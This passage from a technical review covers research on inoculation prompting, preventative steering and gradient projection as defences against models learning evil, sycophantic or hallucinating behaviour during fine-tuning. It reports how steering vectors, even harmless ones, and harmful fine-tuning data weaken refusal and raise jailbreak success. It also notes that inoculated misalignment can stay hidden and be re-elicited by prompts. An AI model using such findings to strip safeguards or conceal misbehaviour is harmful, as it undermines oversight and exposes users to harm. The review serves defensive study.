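The harmless habit mentioned earlier is writing in capital letters. Grant and colleagues converted every answer in the intense data to upper case, then counted the capitals each trained model wrote, so they didn't need a judge.

They also used this test to choose the settings for the main comparison. They chose three inoculation prompts, the smallest number at which the model learned at least half of the habit, and then a steering strength of 2, which gave the closest result. At these settings, the models wrote 54.8 per cent of their letters as capitals with inoculation and 50.8 per cent with steering, compared with 99.4 per cent without a defence.

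| Setting | Evil score | Capital letters (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 93.2 | 99.4 |
| Inoculation, 1 prompt | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Inoculation, 3 prompts | 32.7 | 54.8 |
| Inoculation, 5 prompts | 61.5 | 82.4 |
| Inoculation, 10 prompts | 81.4 | 99.5 |
| Steering, strength 1 | 61.1 | 97.2 |
| Steering, strength 1.5 | 45.7 | 79.4 |
| Steering, strength 2 | 32.5 | 50.8 |
| Steering, strength 3 | 18.4 | 11.5 |
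| Steering, strength 9 | 1.4 | 9.0 |

No setting blocks nearly all of the evil and keeps most of the habit of writing in capitals. Weak steering is somewhat selective: at strength 1, it removes a third of the evil and almost none of the habit. At strength 3, it leaves a fifth of the evil but only about an eighth of the habit, so it suppresses the harmless trait more than the harmful one, even though capitals have no obvious connection with malice. A possible reason is that strong steering makes the activations in training so unlike normal ones that what the model learns doesn't carry over when the vector is removed.

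A single inoculation prompt is no more selective. Grant and colleagues replaced the evil prompt with an instruction to write in capital letters. The model then learned 18 per cent as much evil as it did without a defence, although the new prompt did not refer to evil. Apparently, a prompt that predicts one feature of the data can become a cue for other features by association.

Tan and colleagues had found inoculation to be selective in a similar test. They trained models on answers that were all in Spanish and in capitals, with the prompt "You always speak in Spanish." The models learned to write in capitals but kept answering in English. When Grant and colleagues tried this prompt with their own recipe on answers that Qwen had written in Spanish, both habits nearly disappeared. They traced the difference to whether the loss covers the whole conversation or only the answer, and whether the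 model had written the Spanish itself or translated existing answers. On translated answers, Grant and colleagues' recipe preserved 35 per cent of the capitals. Restricting the loss to the answer raised this to 92 per cent, and Tan and colleagues' full recipe gave 98. On the model's own Spanish answers, Tan and colleagues' full recipe preserved only 58 per cent. Inoculation remained unselective in the reverse test, where a prompt about capitals suppressed most of the Spanish even under Tan and colleagues' recipe.

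A developer therefore can't assume that a prompt or vector will block only what it describes. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, attribute the problem to using the same inoculation prompt on every training example. They find that this weakens the desired trait under ordinary prompts and that prompts that don't ask for the unwanted trait can still trigger it. Grant and colleagues' results suggest that varying the prompt among several requests for the same trait involves a trade-off, because larger sets of prompts preserved more of the capitals only when they also let through more of the evil.

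### Cases the gradient doesn't predict

The sign of the gradient sometimes predicts which vector will work, and it takes little compute to calculate before training. The "evil" vector pushes against both evil and sycophancy, but the sycophancy vector hardly pushes against evil. In training, the "evil" vector at strength 5 lowered learned sycophancy from 94.1 to 59.2, while the sycophancy vector at the same strength lowered evil only from 91.7 to 81.4.

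Hallucination does not fit this pattern. The gradient along its vector changed sign at a strength of about 1.1, but even at strength 9 the hallucination score fell only from 99.3 to 86.0. Inoculation lowered it to 60.7. Steering with a vector for speaking Spanish blocked that habit completely, although the average cosine at the chosen strength was slightly positive. The size of the reversal doesn't reliably predict how well steering works either. Steering reversed the gradient much more in Llama than in Qwen3-4B-Instruct, but Llama ended up with a higher evil score, 55.8 against Qwen's 42.2. One inoculation prompt lowered the two models' scores to 0.9 and 2.2.

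In the Qwen3-4B experiment, the model refused nearly every request to write evil answers, and none of its 1,000 responses counted as evil. The usual procedure therefore produced a vector that separated refusals from normal answers, and steering with it did not work as a defence. Grant and colleagues had to extract the vector from Qwen3-4B's activations on evil text written by another model. Better safety training may make it harder to get a usable vector from a model's own writing.

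Inoculation still has no complete explanation. Grant and colleagues tested whether a prompt is just a complicated steering vector. They averaged the change that the three prompts make to the activations at each layer, then trained a model with those average changes added at all 28 layers instead of the prompts. The evil score was 13.0, lower than the 31.6 with the prompts. But the gradients were less similar to inoculation's (average cosine 0.43) than the undefended model's gradients were (0.67). The test isn't decisive, because a change added at one layer carries forward to the next, so adding the full change at every layer may overshoot.

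The gradient also does not explain why the number of prompts matters so much. Models trained on sycophantic answers with one fixed prompt had an average sycophancy score of 5.6, compared with 79.5 for a model trained with five prompts in rotation. At any single step, the average gradient for a set of prompts is similar to the gradients for single prompts, so the advantage of one prompt must build up over many steps. This may be because a fixed prompt is easier to associate with the trait.

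If so, inoculation may partly hide a behaviour instead of preventing it. *Conditional misalignment* tested models whose training data had taught them to identify as Hitler. With one inoculation prompt, which asked for answers that a well-known 20th-century person might have given, none of the models identified as Hitler when tested without a system prompt, but they did so 90 per cent of the time when the same prompt was restored. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts brought back a suppressed behaviour more strongly when they put the model into an internal state close to its state during inoculated training. Closeness of internal state was a better predictor than similarity to the inoculation prompt in wording or meaning. The evidence is correlational and covers two behaviours in Qwen2.5 models, but it means that a developer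 can't find all the risky prompts by looking for paraphrases of the inoculation prompt.

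## What steering changes besides its target

Steering can suppress its target trait but also unintentionally change other behaviour. Most research on these side effects concerns refusal, a chat model's trained habit of declining harmful requests. A refusal benchmark tests the model on a fixed list of such requests and reports the attack success rate, the share the model carries out. Some tests also use jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past the refusal.

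### Refusal after preventative steering

In the fine-tuning runs described earlier, Tang and colleagues added a sycophancy or hallucination vector at strengths from 0 to 3. They tested refusal in these runs on HarmBench, StrongREJECT and the unsafe prompts from XSTest. The table gives attack success on HarmBench, in per cent. Strength 0 is ordinary fine-tuning.

| Model | Hallucination, strength 0 | Hallucination, strength 3 | Sycophancy, strength 0 | Sycophancy, strength 3 |
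|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 61.0 | 22.0 | 8.2 | 11.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 72.3 | 4.4 | 20 | 14 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 91.2 | 6.3 | 48 | 48 |

Steering with the hallucination vector reduced attack success by 39 to 85 points, although the models still scored 70 or more for hallucination. Most of the reduction came at steering strengths up to 1.25, where hallucination scores were still above 96. A developer who measured only hallucination would have concluded that steering at these strengths did almost nothing.

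The training data partly explains this. Without steering, Llama carried out 61 per cent of the requests after training on hallucination data but only 8 per cent after training on sycophancy data. The hallucination data had apparently made it refuse less often, and the vector may mainly have prevented that change. Tang and colleagues did not run the safety benchmarks on the original models, so it is unclear whether steering restored the original level of refusal or exceeded it.

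A low attack success rate can also mean that a model refuses too much, and the audit does not report how often the models refused harmless requests. The two Qwen models did not refuse everything, since even at high steering strengths they complied with roughly 25 to 43 per cent of XSTest's unsafe prompts. In Llama, attack success on HarmBench fell to a minimum of 14.5 per cent at strength 2.25 and rose at higher strengths.

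Steering against sycophancy had smaller effects, and their direction depended on the benchmark. In Llama, attack success rose on HarmBench, while unsafe compliance on XSTest fell from 8.5 to about 6.5 per cent. The larger Qwen model appeared unchanged on HarmBench, safer on StrongREJECT, where its score fell from 67 to 61 per cent, and less safe on XSTest, where unsafe compliance rose from 42 to 59 per cent.

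The rise in Llama is weak evidence of harm. The HarmBench percentages that Tang and colleagues give to one decimal place all correspond to whole numbers of prompts out of 159, so the rise was probably from 13 prompts to 19. Each point comes from a single training run and has no confidence interval, and a difference of six prompts could easily be chance. The drop in the smaller Qwen model, from about 115 prompts to 7, is far too large to be chance, though another training run might give a drop of a different size.

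These changes did not show up in MMLU scores. Tang and colleagues say the scores varied by at most 2.1 points within any sweep of steering strengths. The two Qwen models' scores fit that limit, but Llama's span 4.9 points, which is compatible with it only if the range combines two sweeps whose scores don't overlap. The midpoints of those sweeps would then differ by at least 2.8 points, so the choice of training data would have affected Llama's score more than steering did.

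### Harmless vectors that weaken refusal

The side effects of steering a finished model are better documented, and most of the findings are less favourable. *Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) studies steering by a developer for ordinary commercial reasons. The paper tests two steering vectors on Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B-it, one that makes a model less likely to refuse harmless requests and one that makes it answer in JSON, a structured data format.

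Llama-3 refused only 2 of 100 harmless requests before steering. The compliance vector removed those two refusals but raised attack success on HarmBench from 2 to 38.5 per cent. That is not very surprising for a vector meant to reduce refusals, but the JSON vector has no obvious connection with safety, and it raised attack success in Llama-2 from 0 to 11.5 per cent. When Xiong and colleagues added an automated jailbreak, attack success in Llama-2 rose from 77 per cent without steering to 95 per cent with the compliance vector and about 89 per cent with the JSON vector.

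The direction of these effects is more certain than their size. On a second benchmark, the unsteered Llama-3's refusal rate was 25 per cent according to one automated judge and 86 per cent according to another. With the compliance vector, the rates were 11 and 30 per cent respectively. The JSON vector lowered each judge's unsteered figure by only 2 or 3 percentage points.

Steering in a random direction can also make a model comply with harmful requests. *The Rogue Scalpel* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) tested this on models of 3 to 70 billion parameters, using 100 harmful requests. The first version of the paper reported that compliance rose from zero to 2–27 per cent, depending on the model and prompt, while the revised abstract gives a range of 1–13 per cent. The judge counted incoherent answers as safe, so gibberish doesn't inflate these figures.

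Korznikov and colleagues also steered with sparse-autoencoder features for harmless concepts such as "brand identity". They first reported that these features did 2 to 4 points more harm than random directions, but in the revised abstract they describe the harm as comparable. No feature made the model comply with half of the harmful requests, and a feature that worked on one request seldom worked on others. A developer therefore can't establish that a vector is safe by reading its label or testing it on a few harmful prompts.

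In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on insecure code, then steered the original model with the average difference between the two models' activations. The steered model gave coherent harmful answers in all 16 categories of two benchmarks, and did so more often overall than the fine-tuned model. Vectors from bad medical, financial and sports advice also increased harmful answers.

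Gulati and Raval subtracted the same kind of difference to repair a misaligned model, so whether such a vector repairs or damages a model depends on whether it is added or subtracted. But Cao and colleagues' two benchmarks consist of harmful requests, so their results show that the vector makes a model comply with bad requests. This is a weaker finding than malicious answers to innocent questions, the effect that Betley and colleagues found.

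### Overlap with the refusal direction

One possible cause is that trait vectors partly align with or oppose the direction that controls refusal. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found such a direction in each of 13 open chat models. They computed it by subtracting the model's mean activation on harmless instructions from its mean activation on harmful ones. If $\hat r$ is this direction scaled to length one, then adding a trait vector $v$ with strength $s$ changes an activation's component along $\hat r$ by $s\,(v \cdot \hat r)$. When $s$ is positive and $v \cdot \hat r$ is negative, steering therefore reduces refusal, whatever else $v$ represents.

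*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) tested steering vectors for traits such as sycophancy, openness, hallucination and willingness to coordinate with other AI systems on six models of 3 to 32 billion parameters. On plain harmful requests, steering usually changed the attack success rate by less than 15 percentage points. When combined with simple jailbreak prompts, steering raised the rate by as much as 57 points or lowered it by as much as 50, depending on the trait.

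For each vector, Li and colleagues measured how fast attack success rose with steering strength, then compared this rate with the vector's cosine with the refusal direction $\hat r$. Under the jailbreak with the clearest effect, the cosine accounted for at least 85 per cent of the variation in this rate in five of the models. In Qwen2.5-7B, a vector with a cosine of −0.1 should add about 12.5 points more attack success per unit of strength than a vector perpendicular to $\hat r$. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-3B, showed no relationship. The correlation and p-value for that model imply that each regression used only about nine vectors.

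Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are more sensitive to the overlap, since the slope steepens from −125 in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen to −193 in the 32-billion-parameter one. But the slopes of their three 7-billion-parameter models, which come from different families, range from −37 to −125, so model family matters about as much as size over this range.

If the component along $\hat r$ were the whole cause, removing it from each vector before steering should have nearly eliminated the effect on attack success. In the five larger models, removing it reduced the effect by only 15 to 25 per cent on average. In Qwen2.5-14B under the same jailbreak, for example, the average change in attack success fell from 20.6 to 17.4 points.

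This is hard to reconcile with how well the cosine predicts the effect. Li and colleagues suggest that $\hat r$ is only one of several refusal directions, and that later layers can rebuild the component along $\hat r$ after it is removed. The cosine may also predict the effect partly because vectors that oppose $\hat r$ share some other content that weakens refusal, and subtracting $\hat r$ leaves that content in place.

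Overlap could also explain Tang and colleagues' hallucination results, but here it would be negative. The hallucination vector contrasts invented answers with ones that probably include many admissions of ignorance, so it may point away from refusal. If it does, fine-tuning with it would leave the model more inclined to refuse, because Grant and colleagues showed that training with a strong added vector leaves a model shifted in the opposite direction. Tang and colleagues suspect this kind of entanglement but did not measure the angle between the vectors.

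In Li and colleagues' models, steering towards sycophancy generally made jailbreaks more successful. By the same reasoning, adding a sycophancy vector during fine-tuning should make jailbreaks less successful afterwards, but attack success on HarmBench fell only in the smaller Qwen model. It stayed level in the larger one and rose slightly in Llama.

### Activations outside their normal range

The effect of random directions on refusal needs another explanation, because they barely overlap with the refusal direction $\hat r$. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{4096} \approx 0.016$ with any fixed direction. Adding a random vector as long as the activation therefore changes the component along $\hat r$ by about 1.6 per cent of the activation's length, which seems too little to switch refusal off.

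Adding a steering vector as long as the activation itself, and roughly perpendicular to it, makes the activation about 41 per cent longer and turns it by about 45 degrees. Korznikov and colleagues used vectors of about this length and some twice as long. The later layers then receive input unlike any in training, and the model's refusal training may not carry over to it.

Korznikov and colleagues and Cao and colleagues both found that, in most cases, harmful compliance rose with steering strength up to a point and then fell as the answers became incoherent. A low attack success rate at high strength may therefore reflect a broken model, so it means little without a measure of coherence.

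Xiong and colleagues suggest that a modest disturbance can have a large effect because a model writes one token at a time, and its first few tokens largely determine whether it refuses. They compared the steered and unsteered models' predictions on the same harmful answers and found the largest differences in the first few tokens. Once an answer has opened with something other than an apology, the model tends to continue without refusing. This would also explain the effect of the JSON vector, which steers the model towards an opening bracket rather than an apology.

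They also found that steering moved harmful prompts towards the region of activation space that harmless prompts normally occupy. In a two-dimensional projection of one late layer, about 60 per cent of the harmful prompts crossed the boundary into that region under either vector. Xiong and colleagues caution that such projections are only qualitative. Without the same plot for a random vector, it is also unclear whether steering made the model represent the prompts as harmless or only made their activations unusual.

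### Side effects beyond refusal

Refusal is the easiest side effect to test for, but steering changes other behaviour too. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) applied five steering methods to Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B to reduce hallucination, reduce bias or make the models answer harmful requests. It then measured the effects on 17 datasets, which cover these three targets as well as social behaviour, reasoning, honesty, moral judgement and political views.

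They call the unintended change entanglement. If $y_d$ is the model's score on dataset $d$, and $n$ datasets lie outside the target, then

$$E = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{d}\left(y_d^{\text{steered}} - y_d\right)^2}.$$

Squaring the changes makes an improvement count as much as a deterioration of the same size. The average can also hide a large effect. If one of 16 datasets changes by 40 points and the rest do not change, $E$ is only 10.

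Social behaviours, such as flattering users or trying to prolong a conversation, changed most, worsening by up to 76 per cent. The conference abstract of *SteeringSafety* also reports that steering a model to answer harmful requests worsened its moral judgement by up to 26 per cent. Steering against hallucination shifted political views by between 21 per cent to the right and 19 per cent to the left, depending on the model. Reasoning hardly changed, with entanglement below 2 per cent in every case. This fits what Tang and colleagues found with MMLU and suggests that capability tests are among the worst ways to detect these effects.

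The target behaviour did not always improve either. Siu and colleagues divide each method's effectiveness by its entanglement, and for hallucination the ratio was below 1 in 13 of 15 combinations of method and model. Four of the five methods had negative ratios in Gemma. Entanglement can't be negative, so those methods must have made Gemma hallucinate more overall.

### Remedies

Removing the refusal component from a vector takes little compute, but Li and colleagues found that it leaves most of the effect. Xiong and colleagues instead rebuilt their compliance vector from new examples, half of them harmless requests with compliant answers and half harmful requests with refusals. In Llama-3, the new vector reduced attack success on HarmBench from 36 to 5 per cent, compared with 4 per cent without steering. Under the automated jailbreak, attack success fell from 93 to 76 per cent, compared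 with 73 per cent without steering.

By those figures, the repair is nearly complete, but the new vector might just have a weaker effect overall. The model refused 1 of 100 harmless requests with the new vector, 2 without steering and none with the old vector. These counts are too small to tell whether the new vector keeps the old one's benefit. Gemma would have been a better test, because the old vector lowered its refusals of harmless requests from 18 to 1 per cent.

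Siu and colleagues tested two more general precautions. The first is a filter that rejects any steering direction that changes the model's predictions on ordinary instructions too much. Without the filter, steering was at least as effective at reducing hallucination and at producing harmful answers, but entanglement rose sharply, often more than doubling.

The second is conditional steering, which acts only when the activations for a prompt cross a threshold. For harmful requests, it was as effective as unfiltered steering and had side effects closer to those of filtered steering. For hallucination, it was generally the most effective of the three settings, with only slightly more entanglement. It worked poorly for bias, probably because the bias questions resemble the ordinary prompts used to set the threshold, so the steering switched on too often. Even where its average results looked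 good, it sometimes failed badly. For example, steering against one kind of hallucination left Llama partly jailbroken and far more openly biased.

This limitation matters for learned misbehaviour because emergent misalignment appears in answers to ordinary questions, where the prompt gives little indication of when to steer. Steering can instead depend on signs of misbehaviour in the activations, but Wilhelm and Kao found that steering only above a threshold reduced cheating less consistently than steering at every step.

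These remedies all apply to steering while a model is in use. A developer could also remove the refusal component from a trait vector before adding the vector during fine-tuning, but Tang and colleagues used theirs unmodified, so the effect on refusal is unknown. If overlap explains their hallucination results, removing that component could weaken the models' refusals, because it would have helped to preserve them.

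## Projecting gradients during supervised fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even without steering. A company that lets customers fine-tune its model may receive data that includes harmful examples, and a small number of these can undo much of the model's safety training. Gradient projection can protect against this by removing the part of each update that would make the model less safe. Developers can also use it to protect capabilities during safety training, which often makes a model worse at other things, such as following detailed instructions. In both cases, the developer computes the projection directions from gradients that are updated during training, so there is no need to extract a trait vector beforehand.

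### The conflict rule

Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, protect safety from customer data. At each step they compute one gradient, $g_{\text{user}}$, on the customer's examples and another, $g_{\text{align}}$, on a small trusted set of harmful requests with safe answers. If the two have a negative dot product, a small step that lowers the customer's loss raises the safety loss, so the gradients conflict. The method then subtracts from the task gradient its component along the safety gradient. With $a$ for the safety gradient scaled to length one, the new task gradient is

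$$g'_{\text{user}} = g_{\text{user}} - (a \cdot g_{\text{user}})\,a.$$

If the gradients don't conflict, the method leaves the task gradient unchanged. The training step uses $g'_{\text{user}} + \rho\, g_{\text{align}}$, where $\rho$ is the weight given to safety.

Yu and colleagues introduced this "gradient surgery" in 2020 for multi-task learning, where several tasks share a network and an update that helps one can harm another. In continual learning, where a network learns tasks one after another, gradient episodic memory (GEM) and gradient projection memory (GPM) use similar projections to preserve performance on earlier tasks.

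Suppose $g_{\text{user}} = (-1, 2)$, $g_{\text{align}} = (2, 0)$ and $\rho = 1$. The dot product is −2, so the rule removes $(-1, 0)$ from the task gradient and leaves $(0, 2)$. Adding the safety gradient gives $(2, 2)$, compared with $(1, 2)$ without surgery. But simply adding the two gradients with $\rho = 1.5$ would also have given $(2, 2)$. In general, when the gradients conflict,

$$g'_{\text{user}} + \rho\, g_{\text{align}} = g_{\text{user}} + \left(\rho + \frac{|a \cdot g_{\text{user}}|}{\|g_{\text{align}}\|}\right) g_{\text{align}}.$$

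Surgery is therefore equivalent to giving safety more weight whenever the gradients conflict. The extra weight is the size of the cosine between the gradients times the ratio of their lengths. At a cosine of −0.05 and equal lengths, surgery raises the safety weight $\rho$ from 1 to only 1.05.

### Results by share of harmful data

In their main experiment, Yi and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B-IT on 1,000 examples. Most came from a task of classifying film reviews by sentiment, and the rest were harmful requests with compliant answers. The safety loss was a KL penalty computed on 100 trusted examples, so it discouraged any drift from the original model's answers to harmful requests. The table shows what percentage of answers to 1,000 harmful prompts a safety classifier flagged as unsafe.

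| Defence | 5% harmful data | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.9 | 51.0 | 53.0 | 54.1 | 53.8 |
| Safety examples mixed into the data | 3.1 | 16.7 | 24.2 | 32.7 | 37.5 |
| Safety prompt left out in training, restored in use | 3.7 | 7.3 | 13.6 | 14.2 | 19.7 |
| SafeGrad | 3.3 | 3.9 | 4.3 | 4.4 | 4.2 |

With 5 per cent harmful data, the simpler defences worked as well as SafeGrad. They became less effective as the share of harmful data rose, while SafeGrad's effectiveness hardly changed. Averaged over the five shares tested, accuracy on the sentiment task was 93.7 per cent with SafeGrad and 94.3 per cent without a defence. Over the same shares, SafeGrad reduced unsafe answers from 53.1 to 2.9 per cent in Llama-3-8B and from 45.5 to 5.8 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B.

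Yi and colleagues attribute the other defences' decline to conflicting gradients. The cosine between the task and safety gradients was 0.02 on purely benign data, −0.05 with 25 per cent harmful data and −0.16 when all the data was harmful. This trend supports their account, but the cosines are small. Removing the part of the task gradient that conflicts with the safety gradient leaves more than 99 per cent of its length at a cosine of −0.05 and about 99 per cent at −0.16. The projection therefore leaves in place most of what the model learns from the harmful examples.

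Much of the protection seems to come from the safety loss. With 10 trusted examples and 10 per cent harmful data, surgery left 31.5 per cent of answers unsafe when the safety loss was ordinary training on refusals, and 4.6 per cent when it was the KL penalty. With 100 trusted examples and 20 per cent harmful data, the figures were 11.7 and 4.4 per cent. Mixing safety examples into the training data left 32.7 per cent unsafe in that second setting, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of surgery either. The 100 safety examples made up only about a tenth of the mixed training data, whereas SafeGrad computes a safety gradient at every step and gives it full weight.

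An experiment is still needed that uses the same KL loss without surgery, at several values of $\rho$. Kaczér and colleagues' KL penalty removed most general misalignment without any projection, although it was applied to the customer's own data and reduced learning of the task. Surgery could still matter more than the small cosines suggest, because the extra weight it gives the safety gradient grows as that gradient shrinks. The safety gradient comes from the KL loss, so it is short while the model resembles the original. Yi and colleagues report the angles between the gradients but not the gradients' lengths, so the size of this effect is unknown.

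The safety term also explains how SafeGrad can succeed where Grant and colleagues' plain removal of a gradient component failed. Their removal only took away the push towards a trait, while SafeGrad also pushes the model back towards the original model's answers. This push weakens as the two models' answers to the trusted requests converge, unlike the constant push that destroyed Grant and colleagues' model.

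These tests only weakly test whether the method handles harms missing from the trusted examples, because the harmful training examples, the trusted examples and the test prompts all come from versions of one dataset, BeaverTails. A customer's data could teach a kind of harm that the trusted examples don't represent, and its gradient might not conflict with theirs. Yi and colleagues also don't measure whether the protected model refuses harmless requests more often. The method used nearly four times as much memory and time as ordinary fine-tuning, mainly because it also runs the original model.

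### Projecting the finished adapter

An earlier method avoids both the safety data and the extra training. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, let the customer's fine-tuning finish and then edit the LoRA adapter. For each layer, they subtract the weights of the base model, which has had no safety training, from those of the released chat model. The columns of this difference $V$ span an "alignment subspace", and the exact projection onto it is

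$$\hat C = V(V^{\top}V)^{-1}V^{\top}.$$

Safe LoRA compares each layer's learned change $\Delta W$ with its projection onto the alignment subspace, and substitutes the projection only where the cosine similarity between the two is below a threshold. In those layers it keeps only the component inside the subspace, whereas SafeGrad removes a component that opposes safety. Safe LoRA relies on the assumption that changes resembling those of alignment training are safe.

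If $V$ is square and has full rank, the exact formula makes $\hat C$ the identity matrix, so the projection changes nothing. Hsu and colleagues' faster version replaces it with $C = VV^{\top}/\|V\|_F$, where $\|V\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of $V$'s squared entries. This matrix multiplies the adapter's component along each singular direction of $V$ by $\sigma_i^2/\|V\|_F$, so it isn't a projection. Components along directions that alignment training barely changed shrink towards zero. The whole adapter can shrink too, which would reduce harmful learning even if the directions had nothing to do with safety.

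On Llama-2-7B-Chat, fine-tuned on 100 purely harmful examples, the faster version did better than the exact one, scoring 1.055 rather than 1.18 for harmfulness on a scale from 1 to 5, and 6.34 rather than 5.96 out of 10 for general answer quality. Hsu and colleagues report that Safe LoRA kept safety close to the original model's on this data. They also report that it reduced harm while preserving performance on the task when the training data mixed 100 harmful examples with 1,000 dialogue summaries. The edit covered about 11 per cent of the layers in Llama-2 but needed up to 35 per cent in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so a developer has to tune the threshold for each model.

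### Protecting capability from safety training

For the opposite purpose, a developer needs gradients that represent the abilities worth keeping. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, take 200 examples of helpful answers and 200 of truthful ones and compute a reference gradient from each set. If the weights change by $\Delta\theta$, the loss on reference set $i$ becomes approximately

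$$\mathcal L_i(\theta + \Delta\theta) \approx \mathcal L_i(\theta) + g_i \cdot \Delta\theta.$$

A small step perpendicular to both gradients therefore leaves both losses almost unchanged. Sun and colleagues convert the two gradients into perpendicular unit vectors and remove each safety gradient's component in the plane these vectors span. Unlike the conflict rule, this also removes components that would improve the reference losses. Because the gradients change as the model learns, the researchers recompute the plane every 30 steps in supervised fine-tuning and every 5 steps in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer over another.

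They applied the method to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 10,000 examples that teach refusal. The table gives the scores for supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. Higher is better for every score, including StrongREJECT, which here measures resistance to two jailbreaks.

| Benchmark | Qwen, original | Qwen, ordinary training | Qwen, projection | Llama, original | Llama, ordinary training | Llama, projection |
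|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic requests refused (WildChat) | 16.0 | 65.8 | 63.6 | 15.8 | 59.4 | 45.8 |
| StrongREJECT | 44.8 | 95.5 | 97.1 | 56.6 | 99.9 | 94.5 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 64.3 | 51.9 | 64.0 | 67.3 | 43.3 | 57.7 |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 3.3 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| MMLU | 73.5 | 72.1 | 70.6 | 71.1 | 69.0 | 70.0 |

Projection most clearly helped with instruction following, where it recovered nearly all of the loss in Qwen and 60 per cent of it in Llama. In Qwen, it reduced safety only slightly but lowered the MMLU score by another 1.5 points. In Llama, it removed almost a third of the improvement in refusing toxic requests.

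Sun and colleagues summarise ten benchmarks in an "average gain", which rose from 34.0 to 42.7 per cent in Qwen and from 19.7 to 33.0 per cent in Llama. These figures match the mean relative change from the original model, which gives great weight to benchmarks with low starting scores. Qwen's gain of 2.5 points on SimpleQA, for example, is 75 per cent of its original score. SimpleQA therefore contributes about 7.5 of the 8.8 points by which Qwen's average improved, and more than all of the improvement in Llama's. It also accounts for the method's lead over GPM in supervised fine-tuning of Qwen, where the averages were 39.1 and 32.6 per cent. Sun and colleagues advise readers to look at the individual benchmarks.

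Recomputing the plane during training was important. In DPO on Qwen, the SimpleQA score was 1.6 per cent without projection, 1.5 with a plane computed once at the start, 2.9 with a new plane every 10 steps and 3.4 with one every 5 steps. A direction that represents a capability at the start of training evidently stops representing it as the weights change.

It is less clear that each reference gradient protects the ability it comes from. In supervised fine-tuning, the truthfulness gradient alone raised Qwen's SimpleQA score from 0.8 to 3.7 per cent, while the helpfulness gradient alone raised it only to 1.2. But when Sun and colleagues replaced both reference sets with 200 school mathematics problems, the score rose to 3.4 per cent, nearly as high as with the truthfulness gradient. Mathematics solutions and truthful answers both give a definite answer, so these gradients may mainly keep the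 model from declining ordinary questions after refusal training.

Under DPO, Qwen's StrongREJECT score rose from 63.6 to 72.6 with projection, while Llama's fell from 97.7 to 85.9. The first-order argument doesn't predict Qwen's increase, since removing part of the safety gradient should slow safety learning or leave it unchanged. Repeated runs would show how much of these changes is due to chance.

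The usual alternative is to mix ordinary examples into the safety data. With 10,000 such examples, Qwen scored only 73.2 on StrongREJECT after both stages of training and followed instructions less well than with projection. Supervised fine-tuning also took longer with mixing, at 4 hours 5 minutes, compared with 2 hours 56 minutes with projection and 1 hour 49 minutes with neither.

### Whether safety has a subspace of its own

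A projection can protect safety without greatly limiting other learning only if the directions that matter for safety differ from those needed for that learning. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in five Llama and Qwen models of up to 7 billion parameters. They built one candidate subspace from the difference between the base and chat models, as Hsu and colleagues did, and another from the change produced by fine-tuning the base model only on safe answers. They ranked the directions in each using singular value decomposition and kept the top $k$. As controls, they used $k$ directions chosen at random from the same ranked lists and $k$ directions from a random matrix.

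They then fine-tuned the safe models on either 20,000 mathematics problems or 4,000 harmful answers, and kept only the part of the weight change inside the subspace. A subspace specific to safety should hold a different share of the weight change from harmful answers than of the change from mathematics problems. The subspace held about the same share of both, and no more than a random subspace of the same size did.

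Ponkshe and colleagues report that keeping the top directions preserved more mathematical ability than keeping random ones, but also more harmfulness. They conclude that the model's behaviour is generally sensitive to the top directions. But the differences can be small. When they kept three-quarters of the directions in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, harmfulness on a scale from 1 to 5 was 1.90 with the top directions, 1.92 with random ones from the same list and 1.83 with the random matrix.

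The next experiment is closer to a defence. The researchers trained on a mixture of 80 per cent mathematics and 20 per cent harmful answers, then removed the part of the change inside the subspace. Harmfulness and mathematical accuracy fell together. Removing the top directions lowered accuracy more than removing random ones did, but reduced harmfulness at about the same rate.

Ponkshe and colleagues also compared the weight changes from mathematics, harmful data and safety training directly. If the columns of $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the main directions of two changes, with $k_1$ and $k_2$ columns, their overlap is

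$$\frac{\|Q_1^{\top}Q_2\|_F^2}{\min(k_1, k_2)}.$$

The overlap score is 0 if the subspaces are perpendicular and 1 if one contains the other. If harmful training mainly reversed safety training, the changes produced by the two should overlap most. They never did, and in some cases they overlapped least.

Finally, the researchers found that activations for harmful and helpful prompts occupy overlapping regions. This is compatible with Arditi and colleagues' single refusal direction, because that direction is a difference between averages, and two groups of activations can vary along the same axes and still have different averages. But because of the overlap, a method can't remove everything connected with harmful prompts without also removing much of what the model uses for helpful ones.

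These results count most heavily against Safe LoRA, which relies on a fixed subspace taken from finished weights. The experiments did not test methods like SafeGrad and Sun and colleagues', which remove only one or two directions at a time and keep recomputing them. The failure of Sun and colleagues' fixed plane agrees with Ponkshe and colleagues' conclusion, since it suggests that no single set of directions keeps its meaning throughout training. SafeGrad also doesn't depend on a separate safety subspace, because it trains on safety at every step.

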